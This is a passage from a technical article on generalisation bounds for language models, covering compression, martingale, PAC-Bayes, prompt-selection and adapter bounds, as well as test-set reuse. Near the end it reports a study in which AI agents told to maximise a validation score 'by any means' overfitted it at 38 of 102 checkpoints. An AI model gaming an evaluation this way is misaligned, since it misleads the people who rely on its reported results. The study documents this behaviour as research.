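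The theorem can still apply to a model trained in a single pass over the data, since the linear classifier in the example also uses each training example only once. Whether it applies depends on how strongly each training example affects the model's prediction on that same example. If the noise had a squared length of s instead of 32, the typical scores would be 4 + s on the training set and 4 − s on the mirrored set. The classifier would get the mirrored set wrong only if s were greater than 4, that is, if the memorised noise outweighed what the classifier learned from the common pattern.

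In pretraining, the memorised part appears to be much smaller. By the earlier estimate, Llama 2 7B could lower its average training loss by only about 0.01 nats per token even if it memorised up to its full measured capacity. If a mirrored corpus existed and raised the loss by a similar amount, a two-sided bound could not be smaller than about 0.01 nats, but a bound close to that size would still be very useful. This is only an analogy, because nobody has found an operation on text that corresponds to negating the noise. Passages that occur many times in the corpus may behave more like the linear example, and so may fine-tuning with repeated passes over a small dataset.

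The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that uniform convergence must fail for pretraining, but it doesn't provide a working bound either. A working bound would require a description of the functions that pretraining can produce, and the function classes in use, defined by architecture or norms, are far larger than that set.

The result of Koehler and colleagues doesn't transfer to language models, because zero training loss would require the model to assign probability 1 to every token in the corpus. The three-part split by Negrea and colleagues holds for any predictor, whether or not it fits the data exactly. A compressed copy of a language model could serve as the surrogate if one can also bound the difference in expected loss between the copy and the original.

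The first theorem of Gastpar and colleagues requires a VC dimension of at least twice the number of training examples, or 980 million for Llama 2 7B with 490 million training sequences. The memorisation experiments suggest a capacity of between 3.5 and 25 billion bits, so the model probably meets this condition. If so, no formula based only on its weights and training data can be accurate for every possible source of labelled sequences. However, the sources in the proof assign labels at random, whereas text is highly structured. A formula could still be accurate for language models if it takes a small value only when a model has learned such structure, for instance when its weights can be compressed.

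## Bounds from the compressed size of the trained model

A compression bound limits a trained model's generalisation gap using the number of bits needed to describe that model. A model from a very large hypothesis class can therefore have a small bound if its own description is short. This approach led to the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

### Charging each model for its own length

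The starting point is the union bound with unequal weights π(h), fixed before the data arrive and adding up to at most 1. If the loss ranges over an interval of length b, it gives

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ b · √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

for every h at once.

We can get the weights π(h) from a code for storing models. Suppose the code stores each function h as a binary file of len(h) bits, and no file is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin flips starts with the file for h with probability 2^(−len(h)). At most one file can match, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the weights. Then ln(1/π(h)) is len(h) · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. If some files are the beginnings of others, we can fix this by adding about 2 · log₂ len(h) bits to each file, a negligible amount for a file of millions of bits.

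We have to choose the code before seeing the data, but an ordinary compression program will do. The ideal file would be the shortest program that outputs h, and the length of that program is called the Kolmogorov complexity of h. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but the length of any actual compressed file of h gives an upper bound on it.

Unlike a bound computed from the architecture, this one can differ between a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels. There are 2^m ways to label m examples with yes or no, but fewer than 2^k files shorter than k bits. A network that fits typical random labels therefore needs a file of about m bits, whichever compression code is used. The bound on its gap is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, which is above the true gap of 0.5. A network of the same architecture trained on real labels may have a much shorter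 file and so a much lower bound.

### Documents as examples

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They treated each document in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, as one independent example and defined its loss as the average loss per token.

To limit the range of the loss, they used prediction smoothing, the mixture with uniform guessing described earlier. A larger weight α on the uniform part narrows the range but can add more to the loss. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, α = 0.1 gives a range of 13.0 nats and adds at most 0.11 nats to the loss, while α = 0.01 gives a range of 15.4 nats and adds at most 0.01. They picked the best α after training and counted it as part of the model's description.

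With a range of 13 nats, keeping the penalty below 2 nats requires a file of no more than one bit for every 15 documents. Finzi and colleagues put the necessary compression at more than a hundredfold. Shrinking an ordinary trained model that far would destroy it, so Lotfi and colleagues trained models from the start in a form that has a short description. Their method, SubLoRA, has three parts:

- The model starts from random weights. A short seed for the random number generator reproduces them, so they cost almost nothing to describe.
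- Training changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 4, the two contain 6,144 numbers instead of 590,000. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning.
- The numbers in the thin matrices are themselves fixed random combinations of the entries of one shorter vector w. Training adjusts only w.

Towards the end of training, Lotfi and colleagues rounded the entries of w to a few levels and stored them with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common values. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It gives the losses in nats, though they report them mainly in bits.

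| Training method | Bound on expected loss | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 8.40 | 7.29 |
| Thin matrices only | 9.07 | 7.77 |
| Random combinations only | 10.11 | 9.60 |
| Ordinary training | 49.0 | 3.01 |
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 10.83 |

For the SubLoRA model, the bound is only about 1.1 nats above the held-out loss. But this model is far worse than the ordinary GPT-2, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that its text is often ungrammatical. The bound on its next-token error rate is 96.4%, which guarantees that it gets at least 3.6% of tokens right.

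They also trained larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, and obtained bounds between 8.28 and 8.39 nats. They conclude that larger models are more compressible. The differences are small, but unlike the capacity bounds, these bounds did not grow when the model became seven times as large. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made the bounds worse, and the bound on the next-token error became vacuous, so the bounds depend on structure in the text.

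### Tokens as examples

A document contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so counting tokens rather than documents as data points would allow a much longer file. But tokens in a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) handled this dependence in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by using a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

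In a fair game, the expected gain on the next round is zero even if the player chooses each stake based on all earlier results. If the stakes are limited, the average gain over many rounds is therefore close to zero, although the rounds are not independent.

To apply this to text, fix a model h and let x_1, …, x_D be the training tokens. For position k, take the expected loss of h on the next token, given the actual context x_1, …, x_(k−1), and subtract the loss on the token that in fact came next:

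Z_k = E[ loss at k | x_1, …, x_(k−1) ] − loss at k

Whatever the context was, Z_k has mean zero given that context. Azuma's inequality then gives the same limit that Hoeffding's gives for independent examples:

Pr[ (1/D) · Σ Z_k > ε ] ≤ exp(−2Dε²/b²)

The proof is also nearly the same. For independent terms, the mean of exp(t · ΣZ_k) is a product of separate means, each at most exp(t²b²/8). In a martingale, we can take the mean over the last token first, holding its context fixed, which removes one factor of at most exp(t²b²/8). We then repeat this for each earlier token, back to the first.

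The weighted union bound works as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

average expected loss in the training contexts ≤ training loss + b · √( (len(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2D) )

The denominator now contains D instead of m. With a penalty of 2 nats, the compressed model can use one bit for every 15 tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, which allows about 600 million bits, or five bits for each weight of the smallest GPT-2. An ordinary trained model can fit within this limit if it is quantised, which means rounding its weights so that each takes only a few bits, so there is no need to train a restricted model.

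Lotfi and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and for Meta's Llama models. They also had the model set α separately for each context, so it smooths less where a confident prediction is safe. Since Meta hasn't published Llama's training data, they computed the Llama bounds on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds still hold because the union bound covers every possible setting of the quantised weights, wherever the weights came from.

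| Model | Training tokens in the bound | Bound on loss (nats) | Uniform guessing (nats) | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 9 billion | 5.27 | 10.83 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 9 billion | 5.89 | 10.83 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 7.26 | 10.83 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 2.97 | 10.38 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 3.13 | 10.38 | 47.9% |
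| Llama 2 70B, 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion | 4.26 | 10.38 | 56.2% |

(The paper elsewhere gives the equivalent of 4.43 nats for Llama 2 70B, but that is almost exactly the value for its chat version.)

All these bounds are non-vacuous, and the models they cover write good text. But within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows, even though larger models predict better. With a loss range of 13 nats and 2 bits per weight, the penalty is about 0.8 nats for 7 billion weights and about 2.6 nats for 70 billion such weights. The tenfold increase in size multiplies the penalty by √10, and the larger model's training loss falls by less than the penalty rises.

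To test whether the GPT-2 bound reflects more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 7.3 nats, against 5.3 for GPT-2. Chains that use more tokens have to store many more counts, so the bound rose to 10.6 nats with two previous tokens, barely below uniform guessing, and was vacuous with four. GPT-2 therefore compresses longer patterns much better than a table of counts does. But a version of GPT-2 limited to four previous tokens had a bound of 5.5 nats, so using the rest of the context lowered the bound by only 0.2 nats.

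### How much of the improvement is due to compression

With 16-bit weights and the 490 million training sequences as the examples, the earlier bound on the gap for Llama 2 7B was 116 nats. The martingale argument lets us use the 2 trillion tokens as the examples instead, which divides the bound by 64, to 1.8 nats. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 2 divides it by another 2.8, a smaller improvement.

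If every model takes exactly 2 bits per weight, all the files have the same length and all the prior weights π(h) are equal. The bound is then the union bound for the finite class of 2-bit networks, which is a uniform convergence bound, apart from whatever Lotfi and colleagues saved by running the files through gzip. A low bound then depends on rounding hardly damaging the model and on the training set having many more tokens than the file has bits, not on the trained model being simpler than others in its class.

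### What the token-level guarantee leaves out

The token-level bound applies to the average loss over the contexts in the training data, with a new next token drawn for each. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not bound the expected loss on new documents.

A model's token-level expected loss can in principle be much lower than its loss on new documents. This would happen if the model recognised the openings of its training documents and predicted well after them, but gave almost no probability to the correct token anywhere else. A standard filter can recognise 490 million openings with a false-alarm rate of 1% using about 10 bits for each, or about 5 billion bits in total. The 2-bit file of Llama 2 7B has 14 billion bits, so neither its length nor the theorem rules out such a model. A document-level bound would cover this case, because it applies to documents that are entirely new.

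Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a model like this. Lotfi and colleagues argue that doing well even in the training contexts requires generalisation, because most contexts allow many different next tokens. They sampled continuations from Llama 2 7B as a stand-in for the true source and found that the next token was quite uncertain, especially at the beginning of a sentence. A model that had only memorised the actual continuations would do badly on the alternatives.

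They also estimated the token-level expected loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and compared it with published results on other tasks. The correlation was 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity. This is weak support, since any two quantities that improve steadily with size will correlate strongly over four models. The correlations also use the estimated loss rather than the bound, which rises as GPT-2 grows while the loss falls.

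The restriction to familiar contexts matters less in some applications. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which amino acid to substitute. Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds between 1.1 and 1.7 nats for models trained on antibody sequences with a vocabulary of 29 tokens, compared with 3.4 nats for uniform guessing.

### Using the variance of the loss

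Azuma's inequality depends on the full range of the loss, no matter how little the loss usually varies. A smoothed loss can reach 13 nats, but it rarely does. Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for the actual variation, following a result that David Freedman published in 1975.

Let κ be the length of the model's file in nats per training token, len(h) · ln 2 / D, plus a negligible term for the failure probability. Azuma's penalty is b · √(κ/2). The new penalty is

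b · κ + q · √κ

where q measures how much the loss varies. When κ is small, κ is much smaller than √κ, so the full range b now does less damage.

The proof starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by a factor at each token. The factor is large when the observed loss is below its expected value, but it includes a correction for how widely the loss varies. This correction is just large enough to keep the factor's mean, given the context, at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking the product's logarithm gives the bound.

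Older inequalities of this kind need the true variance, which is unknown for text. Finzi and colleagues instead compare the loss on each token with the expected loss under the model's predicted probabilities, which one can calculate before seeing the token. The correction therefore depends only on the model and the training data.

They also work out the best amount of smoothing by algebra. The bound for the smoothed, quantised model becomes

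expected loss ≤ training loss of the original + κ · ln V + q · √κ + √(2κ) + quantisation gap

The expected loss is again the average over training contexts. The term √(2κ) is the penalty for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

Their example model has 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, so κ is 3 · 0.693 / 20, or about 0.104. They take 0.1 as a typical value for both q and the quantisation gap.

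| Term | Value (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| κ · ln V | 1.13 |
| Smoothing, √(2κ) | 0.46 |
| Loss variation, q · √κ | 0.03 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.7 |

Finzi and colleagues round κ up to 1/9 and obtain a penalty of 1.8 nats. Adding this to the training loss of about 2 nats bounds the expected loss at just under 4 nats, well below the level near 11 nats at which the bound would be vacuous. Azuma's inequality alone would give a penalty of 3.0 nats for the same κ and a range of 13 nats.

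The theorem was tested on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and versions saved during training are public. The test used versions that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was left out because the rounding failed. The loss variation and the quantisation gap both shrank with model size, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss was tighter for larger models.

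However, these two terms add up to only a fraction of a nat. The other two terms depend on the number of bits per token, which stays constant if the data grow in proportion to the model. At 4 bits per weight and with a vocabulary of 50,000, those two terms total 2.0 nats at any model size. The bound on the expected loss therefore falls with scale largely because the training loss falls.

### How the information in a model grows

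The bound keeps improving only if the compressed file grows more slowly than the training set. Finzi and colleagues use the training curve instead of the weights to argue that it could.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, which takes about as many nats as the model's total loss on that batch. Both then train on the batch, so their models remain identical, and move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model, and the length of the whole message is the total loss during training. Encoding the same text with the trained model would take fewer nats. The difference is an estimate of the information in the model, and it equals the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

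If the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to D^(−0.37), this area grows like D^0.63. Ten times as much data then gives only 4.3 times as much information, so κ falls by more than half. For the Pythia models, the measured information grew roughly like the square root of the number of parameters. These estimates were higher than a simple count of 4 bits per weight, but extrapolation suggests they would fall below that count at about 20 billion parameters.

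This is an estimate, not a strict upper limit, because the subtraction removes too much if the finished model can encode the text in fewer bits, which might be possible. The smoothing term √(2κ) shrinks only half as fast as κ on a logarithmic scale, so it would eventually dominate the bound.

*Requential Coding* (2026) applies Finzi and colleagues' theorem with a much shorter code for the model, based on training data that models generate themselves. On OpenWebText with 2 billion tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, while bounds from ordinary quantisation got worse. With 20 tokens per parameter, the bound on the generalisation gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model.

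These values are hard to compare with the 1.7 nats above. The ordinary GPT-2 has a loss of 3.01 nats per token on this corpus, so a bound of 1.38 suggests that the tokens were much shorter. The trend with model size is more informative. On the same training set, larger models had better guarantees, which a bound that grows with the parameter count could not show.

Even the best of these bounds are probably far above the real gap between training and test loss. Finzi and colleagues write that when language models see their data only a few times, this gap is extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss.

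### From the compressed model to the original

All these guarantees apply to the rounded and smoothed model, not to the original trained model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a tight bound for a modified model need not be informative about the original, because the relation between the two is generally uncontrolled.

Their alternative divides the input space into regions and computes a bound from the training error and the number of examples in each region. For a large image model with a validation error of 20%, the bound on the error is 30%. But the penalty added to the training error doesn't depend on the model. A lookup table that stores the training set has zero training error and would get the same small penalty, but it fails on new inputs. The bound therefore can't hold for every model that depends on the training data,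 although the theorem states that it does.

Bazinet and colleagues deal with the same objection by measuring how often the two models differ. Let f be the original model and h a surrogate that has a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, their answers differ, so

error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree

Estimating the last term requires only fresh, unlabeled inputs. Because neither model was trained on them, an ordinary test-set calculation gives a reliable upper limit on that term. The original can be any model, trained in any way.

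An image classifier had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR10. The error bound for a compressed surrogate was 20.2%, and adding the disagreement between the two networks gave a bound of 35.1% for the original. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

The way they built the surrogate makes this result weaker evidence for compression. They first trained a network on half of the training set, then added a compressed correction and computed the bound on the other half. The best correction took up about 30 bytes and hardly improved the network, so the guarantee came mainly from testing the network on data not used to train it. The tightest bound, 17.4%, used a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, and it included no complexity term.

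They also tested two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss in this experiment could not exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The GPT-2 bound is non-vacuous by only a small margin, mainly because the GPT-2 surrogate approximated the original model poorly.

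Bazinet and colleagues leave text generation to future work. Their method is attractive where labels are expensive, but in next-token prediction the text supplies its own labels, so anyone with fresh text could measure the original model's loss on it directly.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and flat solutions

Instead of rounding weights, one can describe a model by a range of weights that all work about equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution Q over models and charges it for its distance from a prior distribution P₀. In a standard form, with losses between 0 and 1,

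mean R(h) ≤ mean R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q, P₀) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

where both means are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P₀) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P₀(h)) over such models. If Q contains only one model, this is ln(1/P₀(h)), the charge in a compression bound.

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the trained weight is near zero and must be accurate to about 0.01, describing it takes 4.1 nats. If an accuracy of 0.1 is enough, it takes 1.8 nats. Each decimal digit of precision therefore adds about 2.3 nats. A flat solution, meaning one with low sharpness, needs fewer digits, so flatness and compressibility are in this sense the same property.

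The earlier bound, in which the gap depends on the degree and sparsity of the function to be learned, is of this type. It covers yes-or-no functions of T bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over a subset of the bits. The degree is the number of bits in the largest parity, and a function is sparse if it needs few parities. For example, the AND of two bits has degree 2 and needs four parities, counting the constant.

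For each function with no more parities than the context has positions, the proof constructs transformer weights that compute it. If the parities are few and small, this solution has low sharpness, and a PAC-Bayes bound then gives a non-vacuous guarantee for an idealised learner that finds low-sharpness solutions.

The same analysis explains why a chain of thought can help. The parity of ten bits has degree 10, but a model that writes down the running result after each bit only has to compute the parity of two bits at each step, and that has degree 2.

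The weak point is the idealised learner, since the theorem proves that flat solutions exist but not that gradient descent finds them. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap under the usual optimiser, so we cannot safely assume that low sharpness is what makes trained transformers generalise. Natural text also has no known target function whose degree we could measure.

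### Whether compression explains generalisation

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind largely explain why overparameterised networks generalise. In this view, a model can generalise with a large hypothesis class, provided it also has a preference for simple functions within that class, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

The main illustration is a polynomial with far more coefficients than the data seem to need, trained with a penalty that increases for higher powers of x. It fits a line when the data lie on one, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit, but it can also fit noise. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on three problems and at every training set size.

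The ability to fit random labels is not unique to neural networks and doesn't prevent good generalisation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalisation must distinguish a network trained on real data from one trained on random labels. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds do this, but VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not. Wilson also cites a compression bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR10 error of an image classifier with millions of parameters.

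Wilson extends the argument to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. During the second fall, all the networks fit the training data, but the larger ones can be more compressible. One proposed reason is that flat solutions occupy a larger share of the weight space in larger networks. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that gradient descent is not the main source of the preference for simplicity.

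Compression bounds are a convincing answer to the claim that generalisation contradicts learning theory, but they are a less complete explanation of why models generalise. A compression bound shows that a model generalises if its compressed file is short, and we learn the file's length only after training. The main remaining question is why training finds functions with short files. Wilson calls it a fascinating open question why larger models seem more strongly biased towards such functions.

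Some experiments show that compressibility depends on what a model has learned. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic rules, and separately on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell far sooner on the random sequences than on the regular ones.

There is also less for Wilson's argument to explain in language models, since many of them, as Wilson notes, are not overparameterised. A model trained on 20 or more tokens per weight has more examples than weights if each token counts as an example. The bounds for Llama 2 would hold for any network with 2-bit weights and the same training loss, so they are not evidence that Llama 2 is particularly simple among such networks. A bound that depends on the information in the individual model, like the one in *Requential Coding*, comes closer to supporting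 Wilson's argument.

Finzi and colleagues offer a partial account of why rounding the weights raises the loss so little. Near the trained weights, the increase in loss is roughly a quadratic function of the rounding errors. If the loss rises steeply in only a few directions, most of the rounding error falls in directions where it barely affects the loss. They measured the steepness in trained models and found that it drops off quickly after the steepest directions, but they can't explain why. The argument from the training curve is incomplete in the same way. It derives a low information content from the shape of the curve, and would give a different result for a different shape, but it doesn't explain why the curve has the shape it does.

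## How test performance is predicted in practice

Practitioners predict how a model will do on new data by measuring its loss on examples kept out of training. To forecast the loss of a model they have not trained yet, they extrapolate from the losses of smaller models. They rarely use capacity bounds for either purpose.

### Held-out data

By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on n held-out examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.4 percentage points, regardless of the model's size. For Llama 2 7B, the bound from counting 16-bit weights allowed a gap of 890 percentage points between training error and true error, even with 490 million training sequences.

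If smoothing limits next-token loss to a range of 13 nats, 10,000 held-out documents are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 0.18 nats. The compression bound of Finzi and colleagues added about 1.8 nats and, unlike the held-out estimate, does not cover new documents.

When a model sees its training data only once, the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is a test loss because the current weights have not been fitted to that batch. Given the earlier batches, the difference between this loss and the current model's expected loss has mean zero, so the martingale argument for tokens also works for a stream of independent sequences. With a loss range of 13 nats, the average loss over a million sequences is within about 0.02 nats of the average expected loss of the models that made those predictions. Repeated text weakens this argument, and from the second pass onwards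 the batch loss is no longer a test loss.

A capacity bound is therefore of little use for measuring the gap between training and test error. Its remaining use is to explain the gap. A held-out test can show that the gap is small, but not why it is small or whether it would stay small with a tenth of the training data.

### Choosing a prompt

Capacity bounds work much better when the only choice is among a small set of options for a fixed model. Suppose somebody writes 1,000 prompts (instructions placed before the model's input) and picks the one with the lowest error on 5,000 labelled examples. The bound for finite classes implies, at 95% confidence, that the expected error exceeds the measured error by at most √((ln 1000 + ln 20)/10,000), or 3.1 percentage points. For a single prompt chosen beforehand, the margin would be 1.7 points. The model's billions of weights don't enter the bound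 because they were fixed before the examples were drawn.

The list of prompts must also be fixed beforehand. If people revise a prompt after looking at its mistakes, the class contains every prompt they might have written. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) computed bounds for this larger class using CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with one short text per category. The search built each text one token at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary and keeping the one that gave the lowest training error.

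With K categories and k tokens for each, there are V^(Kk) possible sets of prompts, so ln|H| is K · k · ln V. Akinwande and colleagues also computed a second bound, where the prior weight of each set of prompts is the probability that the language model LLaMA-7B assigns to its text. The table gives results for the larger of their two CLIP models.

| Images and prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, equal weights | Bound, language-model weights |
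|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

For ImageNet, the language model reduces the penalty from 20.5 to 7.6 points. The penalty grows with the square root of the description length, so the prompts' descriptions are about a seventh as long as before. The search also could not fit random labels. As Akinwande and colleagues replaced more of the CIFAR10 labels with wrong ones, accuracy on the training and test images fell together.

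These guarantees assume that CLIP's image encoder was trained without the images used to choose the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues say this assumption is hard to verify because CLIP's training data are not public. They acknowledge that the bounds explain why choosing a prompt causes little overfitting, but not why CLIP's features suit so many tasks.

A tighter bound is also a poor reason to prefer one method over another. With 20 images per category from CIFAR10, the searched prompts had a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63%. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's output vectors, had a test error of 3.8%, but its bound was 259%, which is vacuous because error can't exceed 100%.

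People often tune prompts on even fewer examples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) optimised prompts for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using up to 160 labelled comments per prompt. To make the weights more informative, they first told the language model what the prompt was for. Their best upper bound on the error, at 90% confidence, was 46.8% for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. For a single prompt fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound only 8.5 points above the error measured on 160 comments.

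Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study how the number of examples must grow with the length of the prompt. For every prompt of at most k tokens, they use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference between success rates on m examples and on new data by

( √(8k · ln(V + 1)) + √(ln(1/δ)/2) ) / √m

The number of examples therefore grows in proportion to prompt length. They also construct a transformer and a data source for which some prompt with a length of order m does well on the examples but fails on nearly everything else, so no general theorem can improve on this proportional growth. The constant can be improved, however. For k = 20, V = 50,000 and m = 5,000, the formula gives 61 points, while simply counting the prompts gives about 15.

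### Adapters

A low-rank adapter contains more numbers than a prompt but far fewer than the whole model. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses a localised form of Rademacher complexity to bound the excess loss of an adapter of rank r and width d, trained on m examples, by order rd · ln m / m, with a lower bound of order rd/m. For r = 16 and d = 4,096, rd is about 65,000, so the guarantee needs a large dataset even ignoring constants. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) finds a generalisation gap of order √(r/m), up to logarithms, for adapters with random factors.

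Neither result gives a numerical guarantee for a particular model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained such guarantees for a model with 4 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer and a program checks it, for example by running unit tests. Zhu and colleagues first trained an ordinary adapter with this method. They then trained a tiny adapter to imitate the result and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The penalty in a compression bound depends only on the size of the final file, so the size of the first adapter does not weaken the guarantee.

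The bound must also account for randomness in the answers, since the model samples each token. The solution is to draw the random noise separately, add it to the token scores and choose the token with the highest total. An answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the adapter, so the usual union bound applies.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. The bounds for standard adapters on the same model were vacuous at every level of rounding. With the 456,285 problems in the mathematics dataset, a penalty of 7 points limits the file to about 5,000 bits.

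A held-out set would give a tighter guarantee. With 4,096 problems set aside, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true accuracy is within 1.9 points of the measured accuracy, for an adapter of any size.

### Using a test set more than once

If developers adjust their model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test set and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, even if nobody sees the test questions.

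A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can score about 60% on a hidden test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by using the scores of earlier attempts. The contestant submits 1,000 random answer sheets and learns the score of each, most of which are within a point of 50%. Reversing every sheet that scored below 50% leaves each sheet right about 50.4% of the time on average. The contestant then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets, which combines their small advantages into a score of about 60%, although on new questions the contestant would still be guessing. If the contestant had fixed all 1,001 sheets in advance, the union bound would have limited the gap between test score and accuracy on new questions to 2.3 points.

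The test set needed to score k models accurately grows like log k if the models are fixed in advance. If each model depends on earlier scores, the required size grows like √k in the worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a remedy by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, in which a leaderboard releases a new score only when a model clearly beats the record. The required size then grows like log k again. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements get the same protection without a formal rule.

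Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can disappear when models compete on many criteria. If users can weight the criteria freely, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and people learn something about the test set from each new record. The requirement still grows like log k for a fixed number of criteria, but it grows like √k once there are on the order of log k criteria.

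Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for choosing between two existing models on each question and combining the rules by majority vote. When the benchmark revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

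Evidence from ordinary development is more reassuring about test-set reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites replications in which researchers collected new test images for CIFAR10 and ImageNet by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but small differences between the new and old images caused most of the drop, rather than years of reuse. According to Allouah and Duchi, the new tests also ranked the models in largely the same order. A study of over 100 Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting.

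Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether short descriptions explain this. AI agents developed models for eight tasks, with repeated feedback from a validation set. Another agent compressed each successful strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only this prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens were largely enough. A language-model recipe with about 30 unusual settings could still be reproduced from a 16-token prompt, but not from an 8-token one.

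The theory is again a union bound, taken over research strategies instead of weights. For 5,000 validation examples and arbitrary 32-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound allows a gap of about 19 points between validation and test performance, so the experiment is better evidence than this figure. A second experiment gives a tighter bound. Its agent learns only whether each of 50 models beats the previous best, and it stops after seven improvements. It has at most 14 million possible histories when it reaches the seventh, which reduces the allowed gap to 4.7 points.

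Bertran and colleagues also told agents with access to the validation data to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, and this advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the compressed prompt. Ordinary research therefore seems to use short strategies, but developers can end up with longer ones if they try to maximise the test score.

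### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination is a more direct failure, where the test questions end up in the training data. A model can then score well by recalling the answers, and using a larger test set doesn't correct for this.

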